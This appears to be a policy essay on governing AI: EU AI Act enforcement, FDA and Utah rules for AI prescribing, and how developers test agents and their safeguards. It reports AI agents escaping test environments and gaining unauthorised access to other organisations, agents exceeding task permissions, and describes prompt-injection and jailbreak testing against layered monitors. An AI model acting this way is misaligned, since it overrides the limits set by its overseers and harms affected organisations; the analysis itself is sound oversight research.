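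In July 2026 several civil society organisations wrote to the Commission, urging it to use its powers early and to impose penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the signatories, told Tech Policy Press (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

### The AI Office's powers, staff and first actions

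The AI Office has strong formal powers to supervise AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, sets them out in four new articles. The office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order access to an AI system. It can make a company's promises legally binding and fine the company for breaking them. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it delays complying.

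The AI Office has few people to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports a new enforcement team of 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030. That figure is for supervising general-purpose models, so hiring tools, chatbots and platform systems would add to the work.

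Outside experts and complaints may help regulators. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a panel of 60 independent scientists who support the AI Office and the national authorities. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists a public complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The start-up could use the last channel to report an LLM developer that withholds information it must provide.

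The AI Office's first known actions concerned models. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) put the number of companies at more than 30. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said in September that it could restrict or recall models in extreme cases.

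The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers during the summer. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, noted that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

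These agents are systems and not just models, and each company built its own agent on its own model. If the Act applies to them, the ownership test would therefore prevent a dispute over who investigates, but it would not determine whether the Act applies before a product reaches the market.

The AI Office must publish any decision under its new powers over AI systems that makes commitments binding or finds a breach. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, which is unsurprising because enforcement began only four months earlier and the first high-risk duties do not apply for another year.

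### Ownership as a test

An authority can usually apply the ownership test quickly, because the companies' documents should show who developed the model and the system. The FDA's test of a product's primary mode of action, by contrast, requires a scientific judgement that experts can dispute. Ownership is also harder to change than a product description, although a company could still reorganise itself or switch models.

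The test also reflects who has the relevant information. The developer of the first hiring tool can explain both how the LLM was trained and the instructions that make it rank candidates. The AI Office can put all its questions to that one company and use what it already knows about the LLM. The start-up can explain only its own work, so any authority investigating its tool needs a second source.

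But besides access to the model, a supervisor judging a hiring tool needs to know how employers use rankings, which groups face discrimination, and what national employment law allows. A national authority is more likely to have that knowledge, or to know the labour inspectors who do. Three of the four exceptions concern what a system is used for, so the legislators accepted that its purpose can matter more than its owner. They explained the exceptions partly by pointing to specialist supervisors in some sectors, but hiring often has no such supervisor.

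The ownership test is a reasonable starting point because it does not change the duties. Both hiring tools must meet the same standard of accuracy, and the LLM's developer cannot escape a duty by changing supervisor. Enforcement could still be uneven. The start-up might face a national authority with plenty of time while the developer waits in a queue at a small office in Brussels. The reverse could also happen, since some national authorities may be even more understaffed.

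Two changes would reduce that risk without replacing the test. The law could require the AI Office and national authorities to share their findings whenever systems with the same purpose use the same model. The AI Office must already tell the relevant national authorities what it learns when outside experts help it monitor systems, but Article 75 includes no general duty to compare similar systems. The law could also let a national authority act within its own country if the AI Office declines its request or misses the four-month deadline. Article 75 provides no default when the deadline passes, unlike the FDA's 60-day rule, and the provider can keep selling the tool.

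## Medical AI in the United States: FDA software rules and Utah's prescribing pilots

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products, and each state licenses the doctors and pharmacists who use them. An AI system that writes prescriptions could fall under both FDA and state authority, because it is software that does part of a doctor's job. The EU has a written rule for choosing between the AI Office and a national authority, but no US law settles whether the FDA or a state should lead on AI prescribing. Utah has gone ahead with prescribing pilots while this remains unsettled.

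### When software counts as a device

The law's definition of a medical device covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease, as Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes it. That would include a great deal of ordinary hospital software, so in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress exempted some of it. One exemption is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide what to do for a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington (2026), both from law firms, describe parts of the test. The software must meet four criteria:

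1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options to that professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

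The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on 6 January. The main relaxation is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation instead of several options, if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria.

The FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment, and its commissioner presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. An LLM therefore has to meet the same criteria as a rule engine.

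The fourth criterion is harder for an LLM to meet than for a rule engine, which can display the dose limit it applied and the guideline behind it. An LLM can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it produced the recommendation. A doctor's check of the recommendation against the patient's record may still satisfy the criterion, but only if the doctor has the time and the right record. The medication assistant from the earlier example might qualify for the exemption while a doctor approves every order, but it would be much harder to exempt if it sent orders by itself.

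The FDA's three medical centres and its Office of Combination Products also describe their general approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products* (2024, revised in 2025). They promise to coordinate and to develop methods that work across different products. The paper treats AI as one broad category and does not set separate requirements for generative models. It lists guidance on "predetermined change control plans", which matter for any model that its developer keeps updating. In such a plan, a company describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make those updates without a new application. The EU AI Act treats changes planned in a provider's first assessment in much the same way.

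### Products with several functions

Many products combine a function that counts as a device with others that do not. The Cures Act bars the FDA from regulating the exempt functions as devices but lets it assess their effect on the device function. In guidance from 2020, the agency asks companies to determine whether each of the other functions affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review and, if so, whether that effect could increase risk or make the function under review work less well. If it could, the company should include the effect in its risk analysis and show how it controls the risk.

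Suppose a company sells a program that recommends whether to renew a prescription, and the FDA treats that function as a device. The same program reads the drug's name and dose from a photograph of the bottle, books appointments and stores receipts. Storing receipts is irrelevant to the review, but the label reader matters because if it misreads 50 mg as 5 mg, the renewal function will base its recommendation on the wrong dose. The company would have to show that it tests for this error, perhaps by comparing the photograph with pharmacy records.

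This is closer to a test for interaction risk than the FDA's procedure for choosing a lead centre is, but the reviewer depends on the company to identify the connections. The policy also concerns functions within one product, so it would help less in a hospital that connects programs from four vendors, where no vendor's application would cover the whole chain.

### Clearance by comparison with an older device

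A program that counts as a device usually reaches the market through "substantial equivalence", the easier path that most device makers use. The company names an older device with the same intended use. If the two work differently, the company must also show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

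An AI program can therefore rely on a predecessor that contains no AI. For example, an older program might measure a spot on a lung scan with a formula an engineer wrote, while a new one makes the same measurement with a neural network. The older program's record is evidence that the measurement is useful, but it provides very little information about which patients the network will get wrong, because the two programs fail for different reasons. Infuse posed a similar problem because it combined familiar cages with an unfamiliar protein.

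Small losses can also build up over several generations. If the first program finds 90% of dangerous spots, and each of five successors finds two percentage points fewer than the one before, the last finds 80%. Each loss might look acceptable by itself, so the FDA could miss the total decline unless it also compares the latest program with the first.

The best defence of the system is that the FDA can ask for tests on patient data and reject a comparison when the new technology raises different safety questions. If a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predecessor, the company can use a separate route. Demanding full approval for every AI program would also discourage companies from fixing known faults. But whether the comparison works depends on how much new evidence the FDA asks for, and a reviewer who sees a familiar purpose may ask for too little.

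Other critics think the FDA already regulates too much software. According to Covington, some companies and commentators, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, complained that the 2022 guidance on decision support added conditions that were not in the statute. They thought this held back useful tools. For example, a records company might leave out a warning about a likely infection because adding it would turn an ordinary feature into a medical device. The 2026 guidance answers part of that complaint, but it also means hospitals must judge more of this software without an FDA review.

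### How Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree to relax a state rule for one company while the company tests one product, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For medicine, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice.

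Doctronic, an AI health company, signed the first medical agreement in October 2025. Its system renews existing prescriptions for $4 each, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Legion Health and August AI later joined with their own renewal pilots. In October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI also issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne.

Doctronic's system has many parts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out the steps:

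- An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
- The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and image-recognition software reads the name, drug and dose.
- The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
- The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, symptoms and recent changes in health.
- It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

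Nolla's patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The AI then grades their acne and proposes a treatment, and the whole process takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

In both pilots the state has combined an AI's judgement with fixed limits and human review:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
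|---|---|---|
| The AI decides | Whether a renewal is appropriate | How severe the acne is and which treatment suits it |
| Fixed rules limit | The drugs, to nearly 200; the supply, to 30, 60 or 90 days; no controlled drugs, new drugs or changed doses | The drugs, to a short list of skin treatments; the patients, to adults without severe acne, pregnancy or certain other conditions |
| Physicians decide | Every renewal at first, then the cases the system passes on | Every prescription at first, then the cases the system passes on |
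| Pharmacists can | Refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician | Contact a licensed professional at the company |

### What the fixed rules depend on

Nolla's limits are easy to test as written. For example, a tester can enter an age of 17 and confirm that the program stops. The limit on severe acne blocks anyone who scores above 3.5 on a standard clinical scale, but the AI assigns the score. If the AI gives a patient with severe acne a 3, the rule will work as written but still let the prescription through. The hiring filter in the EU example had the same weakness.

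Doctronic's limits do more to contain a mistake. The system cannot choose a new drug or raise a dose, so the worst ordinary error is to continue a treatment that should have stopped. That can still be serious with a drug like metformin, which is on the list, because a patient whose kidneys have weakened may need less of it or none. Under the agreement, the AI asks whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests. The pharmacy network supplies prescription records, but the listed steps do not include fetching test results, so a patient who remembers having a blood test but not what it showed could pass.

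Blood pressure raises a similar problem. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a common treatment for high blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can. This is a good reason to involve the pharmacist more closely, although many doctors also renew such prescriptions without taking a reading.

Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation for errors, but that model would not have the blood test results either.

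### Oversight that loosens in stages

Both pilots start with physicians approving everything and then give the AI more freedom:

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | One physician, for the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | Two physicians, for the first 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Every case, at least weekly, for up to 500 patients |
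| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

To advance, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with its physicians and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

Doctronic's first stage originally covered 250 patients in total, so 250 patients renewing blood pressure pills could have qualified the system to renew blood thinners without a physician ever having checked its blood thinner renewals. The office changed this so that each group of drugs must reach 250 by itself, and it removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list moves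 to the next stage.

These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If 3% of Nolla's prescriptions caused a serious injury, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. With 250 prescriptions, there would be the same chance of missing an injury rate of 1.2%. Acne cream is unlikely to injure anyone that often, so Nolla's test is defensible. Samples this small are harder to defend for blood thinners, where a much lower rate of serious bleeding would matter.

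The agreement target is also easier to pass than it looks. If physicians' true rate of agreement with Nolla's AI were 93%, it would still reach 95% in about three out of ten samples of 100.

Comparing the AI's decisions with physicians' decisions also misses errors caused by a shared record, because a physician who reads only the history the AI collected may approve the same wrong renewal. The office could check for these errors by having physicians phone a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's decisions.

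Sampling in the last stage is even weaker. Suppose Doctronic renews 10,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time. Sampling can show that general performance has got worse, but to catch rare errors, the state depends on complaints, pharmacists and reports of side effects.

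The state can also tighten oversight again in pilots like Nolla's. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, which suspends independent prescribing and returns every case to physicians. This safeguard is useful, and a single approval before sale would not provide it, but it works only if someone connects an injury to the prescription.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

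Every prescription carries a physician's name and licence, even after physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents this as a guarantee that someone is accountable, and adds that physicians' licensing standards are "untouched".

The Doctronic agreement does not fit that description. The Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain rules, including those on unprofessional conduct, against a physician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber". The promise applies only if the physician does not interact directly with the patient or another health professional, so a physician who phones a patient to check something could lose the protection. The state presumably meant to shield physicians who only lend their names to the system, but the condition gives them a reason to stay uninvolved.

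The agreement waives none of patients' legal remedies, so they can still sue. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves. Under its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla also may not disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Patients would probably have clearer rights than those who sued over Infuse, because neither pilot depends on full FDA approval.

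None of this requires anyone to prove beforehand that the system is safe. Both agreements make the company responsible for the system's operation and state that Utah is not endorsing or approving it. A patient could sue the named physician, but from the second stage on, the physician may not have seen the prescription until after the patient received it.

### The evidence so far

About three months after its launch, Doctronic's system was still in the first stage. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, gave an update based on two monthly reports. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely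 to harm typical users.

The update did not include an agreement rate or the number of renewals. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had postponed most of that measurement until it knew more about safety. Patients and pharmacists had described some advantages, such as service in several languages and at any hour. The absence of serious incidents is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a physician approved every request.

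Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI chose the same main diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. The company's chief executive was one of the study's authors. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should continue a medicine they already take. Nolla says it tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

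There is a case for the pilots even if AI is not as good as an attentive doctor. All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county, doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and some patients run out of medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that Utah also lets pharmacists give emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. But those refills come from a licensed person and usually last 30 days. One pharmacist's bad habit also affects only that pharmacist's customers, while a fault in Doctronic's software could affect all of its patients on the same day.

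### The medical board's objection

Alan Smith, the head of Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned about Doctronic's pilot from the news. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor, according to the agency's report, which ABC News published as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme.

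The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were still approving every renewal. It also reminded board members that their role was only advisory, and suggested that they had broken the spirit of the open meetings law by writing the letter privately.

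The reply was reasonable about the first stage, but the board was worried about later stages. Having physicians approve each renewal could not show that renewals would be safe without their approval. The state promised to share agreement rates with the board and to discuss future proposals. A working group from the board now meets regularly with the AI office, and board members helped develop Nolla's pilot. Doctors are therefore involved earlier than before, but they still cannot stop a pilot they consider unsafe.

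### Does the FDA have to approve these systems?

Under the FDA's criteria, both systems look like devices once they prescribe without a professional's prior approval. The exemption for decision support covers software that helps a professional decide, and at that point no professional is deciding. Software that advises patients directly is also generally a device, according to a summary of the FDA's 2026 guidance published by the CITI Program, which trains researchers. Nolla's system also analyses photographs to assess a medical condition, so it probably fails the exemption's first criterion at every stage.

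Doctronic's status in the first stage is less clear, because a physician reviews each recommendation and might be able to check the basis for it. The software could then change from arguably being decision support to being a device when the state lets it advance, without any change to its code.

Utah and Doctronic regard prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published an argument that the system still meets the FDA's definition of a device, and noted that the agency had not commented publicly on the pilot. Deseret News (2026) quotes the columnist Leana Wen as writing that the FDA had indicated such systems were outside its scope. That is hard to reconcile with Penn LDI's account, and such an indication would not be a formal ruling. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether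 they had sought the FDA's permission.

The two views call for different kinds of evidence. If the AI resembles a new doctor, it makes sense to let it work under supervision and trust it with more as it succeeds, but if it is a product, its maker should prove that it works before selling it. Both approaches have merit for software that does a doctor's job. A regulator could ask for a trial first and supervised use afterwards, though Utah has asked mainly for supervised use.

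Federal drug law, which Utah cannot waive, also requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe certain drugs. A pharmacy that dispenses them without a valid prescription may be "misbranding" them, which can carry civil or criminal penalties. University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* summarises the work of scholars who ask whether AI prescribing breaks this rule. One possible answer is that the order carries a physician's name, but a court might not accept this if the physician had never seen the order.

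### What each authority can require

Within Utah, the AI office does lead. It coordinates the reviewers, sets the conditions with the licensing division and can end a pilot at any time. No one leads across the state and federal authorities:

| Authority | Can require | Cannot require or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI office | Limits on drugs and patients, stages of review, monthly reports, audits | Cannot waive federal law, or grant relief without the licensing division |
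| Division of Professional Licensing | Its own consent to a pilot; compliance with licensing law outside the agreed exceptions | Cannot punish conduct it has agreed to overlook while the company keeps to the terms |
| Medical licensing board | Nothing binding; it reviews proposals and advises | Cannot suspend a pilot |
| Pharmacy regulators | That licensed pharmacists follow the rules on dispensing | Have no veto over the AI under the agreements |
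| FDA | Evidence before sale, and control of later changes, if the system is a device | Does not license doctors or decide who may practise medicine in Utah |

Under both agreements, each company must obtain any federal permission it needs and show it to the office on request. Neither agreement requires an FDA decision before the pilot starts. If Doctronic concludes that it needs no permission, Utah treats the question as federal, and the FDA stays silent, the system can operate without anyone having checked it as a medical product.

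Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly revise its safety settings. Suppose the company replaces its language model after the system has reached the sampling stage. The agreement does not automatically return the system to the first stage, so the 250 approvals in each drug group would be for decisions made by the old model. The office could demand a new review if it learned of the change and understood its importance. If the FDA had cleared the system as a device, the company would need either an agreed plan for such updates or, for an important change, a new application.

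ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that a bill in Congress would let AI qualify as a prescriber only if the state authorises it and the FDA approves it. The bill had not left committee when Penn LDI discussed it. Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, are waiving rules for AI.

The FDA is better placed to lead the review of evidence, because it can require tests before the system treats any patients and its policy on multiple functions already covers how one part affects another. Utah is better placed to control how quickly the system gains independence and to hear from local pharmacists. Waiting for the FDA would cause delay, which matters in counties with few doctors, so the state could reasonably keep allowing the system's prescriptions, with a physician approving each one, while the FDA decides.

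Utah could arrange this without new legislation. A company can ask the FDA in writing how it would classify a product, and the law gives the agency 60 days to reply. The AI office could require that reply before the second stage, when patients can receive prescriptions that no physician has approved.

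## How AI developers oversee products assembled from many parts

Most AI products reach the public without approval from any outside authority. The developer tests the product under its own policy, decides whether to release it, and often publishes the test results in a system card. If the developer sells only a model, it is fairly clear what to test. But if it adds filters, a web browser and access to the customer's files, testing the model alone doesn't cover the whole product.

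### ChatGPT agent and its "High" rating

In July 2025, OpenAI combined several earlier products into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists the parts: a research tool for reading many web pages and writing reports, a remote browser that the model operates using visual input, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. The model belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

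OpenAI treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe harm. That rating means that a system could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. According to Fortune (2025), no earlier OpenAI product had received it. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it thought that several recent improvements, which had each looked minor, could together have crossed it. The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX had also wanted the FAA to consider accumulated changes together.

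SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. The agent did better than o3 on tasks where consulting several sources helped a lot, and about as well on the rest. On ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This sample is very small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. The agent's model was also new, so the tools may not explain the whole gain. But if they explain even part of it, testing the model without them would have understated the risk.

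The agent also seemed to change while SecureBio was testing it. It stopped running long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3 on two sets of questions, so anyone relying on those scores would probably have underestimated the finished product.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI warned that these attacks could do more damage than before because connecting the parts gave the agent more tools at once. For example, a page might tell the agent to open a private file through a connector and type the contents into a form. When tested alone, the model resisted 67% of attacks that told it to fetch private data, compared with 75% for an earlier browsing product that ran on o3.

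OpenAI therefore restricted what the product could do. The agent asked the user to confirm purchases and emails, and it paused on sensitive websites if the user stopped watching. The terminal could download only certain images and data. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so attackers could not steal information from it. OpenAI trained the confirmations into the model, but a test of the model alone would have missed the other measures.

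To prevent misuse in biology, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two monitors. A fast classifier picks out material about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may safely see it. OpenAI published a separate result for each safeguard:

- The model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from testers with relevant doctorates.
- The classifier caught 96.0% of material about biology.
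- The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a difficult test set.

If the three failed independently and did equally well on the same prompts, the share of difficult prompts that produced a harmful answer would be:

12.1% × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%

OpenAI measured each safeguard on different material, and a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the monitors. Measuring how often all the safeguards fail together requires attacking the assembled product. OpenAI recruited 16 experienced testers to try such attacks.

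### Testing the bare model and testing the product

Developers now publish both kinds of test, sometimes side by side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out in September, includes these:

| Subject of the test | What OpenAI ran |
|---|---|
| Difficult examples of harmful requests | The model without the product's safeguards |
| Jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into harmful answers | The model without the product's safeguards |
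| Conversations that hint at self-harm or violence | The model alone, and with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations |
| Conversations with people under 18 | The model with its protections for minors switched on |
| Misbehaviour during ordinary programming work | The model in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding product |

Testing the model without the filters shows how much the product depends on them. If the model refuses almost every harmful request by itself, a broken filter matters less. If the model does poorly, the product may still be safe, because the filters may catch what the model lets through. The developer has to test the model and filters together to find out.

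Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in the company's framework. OpenAI defines that level partly by what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so the rating assumes the model is combined with other parts. At this level, the framework requires safeguards during development and internal use, before the model is released. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks in August while it secured its research systems.

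Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Testing the underlying model alone could not determine whether either product was fit for release, because the safeguards are the main difference between them. The choice of customers also matters. Anthropic decided against a general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work.

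### A new product on the same model

On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI used it in a product called dots. A dot is an AI agent that runs continuously. It has its own computer and browser in the cloud, follows up on work by text message, email and Slack, and can hand tasks to other agents. OpenAI added an appendix on dots to Astra's system card.

OpenAI reused Astra's ratings for biology and cyberattacks and reported no new capability tests in those fields. This is a form of component-level certification within one company. Reusing the rating seems safe for cyberattacks, because Astra already had the highest rating. It is more doubtful for biology, where Astra was rated one level lower and ChatGPT agent had done better than o3 on tasks that needed many sources. The original tests of Astra may have included enough tools to resolve this doubt, but readers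 can't confirm that from the appendix.

OpenAI repeated many of its behaviour tests with the new "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. In one test, it ran dots 100 times and sent it 500 emails each time, a third of them malicious. None of the attacks succeeded. With only 100 runs, the true chance of a successful attack in a run could still be as high as about 3%, and real attackers may be more inventive than the AI model that wrote these emails.

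Human testers found weaknesses in how dots asked for permission and handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed the rules about confirmation and retested selected scenarios. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities, reasoning that attackers would usually need a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

The most useful new test covered long sequences of work. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a last one, and checked whether they did anything the current task did not allow. It found moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of samples with twelve, and no severe violations. If every task had carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve tasks would have been about 14%. The risk per task may therefore grow as unfinished work and old permissions build up, although a small sample could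 also explain the gap.

OpenAI gives carrying information between unrelated tasks as an example of a moderate violation. In an office, that may only be embarrassing. But if the medication assistant worked through a ward in one long session, each task would concern a different patient, and the same mistake could put one patient's allergy or kidney result into another's prescription. OpenAI's "moderate" rating would therefore not apply in the hospital, even if the error were equally common there.

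### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees studies the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. For both Astra and dots, the group worked from an internal report on the safeguards, and OpenAI published a summary that left out details that might help attackers. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the equivalent decision to its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Outside testers such as SecureBio can influence these decisions but can't block a release.

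The leaders in charge of OpenAI's products have one advantage over the regulators in the earlier cases, because the company controls the model, the harness and the monitors, and they can examine all of them and order a change to any. In the experiments on agent teams, the best remedy also gave one coder that kind of authority. The drawback is that these leaders also benefit from releasing the product on time.

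### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties on models. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The chapter applies to models and not to finished systems, but developers who follow it should still consider the software that others will foreseeably build around a model. Their tests should account for the tools that users are likely to give the model, so if a model is dangerous only when it can run code, the developer should test it with that ability.

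The chapter also asks each developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risks at senior level, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the process is working, which is the job of an internal or external auditor. The developer sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. It must update the report if a change undermines its earlier reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include giving the model new tools and building it into systems in new ways.

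OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies can meet several sets of rules with one document. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the public summary required by the Code and the safety framework required by a California law on advanced AI.

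The start-up that builds the medication assistant would not normally have to follow this chapter, because it does not develop the model. The chapter is about dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control, so even a developer that follows it fully could do so without checking whether its model can renew a metformin prescription.

### The American commitments

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general, not just the most advanced models.

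Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These duties apply to a company and don't specify whether the auditor examines models, products or both. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its procedure for Astra could miss a fault that appears in dots. The January standards could prevent this by requiring the auditor to choose a few finished products each year and trace how the company tested the connections between their parts. Even then, the commitments would cover the medication assistant only if one of the six companies built it.

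### Dividing accountability into layers

When several companies supply the parts, no single leadership team can order changes to all of them. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and proposed dividing it among four groups. Providers supply the model, integrators build an application around it, deployers put the application to use, and overseers review it from inside or outside the organisation. The proposal sorts the evidence that these groups must produce into four layers:

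- **The model:** its developer records the version, the training data and the known risks.
- **The application:** the integrator and the deploying organisation record the sources, the filters and the rules for when the system should decline to answer.
- **Human review:** a named professional checks the output and can overrule it.
- **Governance:** the deploying organisation investigates incidents and compensates people who were harmed.

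The main example resembles the medication assistant. A clinician asks for a summary of a patient's options for blood thinners. The application finds the relevant guidelines, cites a source for each statement, and declines to answer on one point where its confidence is low. The clinician deletes an unsupported sentence and records why. Auditors later find that the application often declines to answer on the same point, and the hospital reconfigures the application.

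The layers make some hidden decisions visible. Suppose the application sends an answer for extra review if the guidelines support fewer than 85% of its statements. Somebody had to choose 85%, and a lower figure would have saved staff time but let more errors through. Under the proposal, a named person has to record that choice and the reasons for it.

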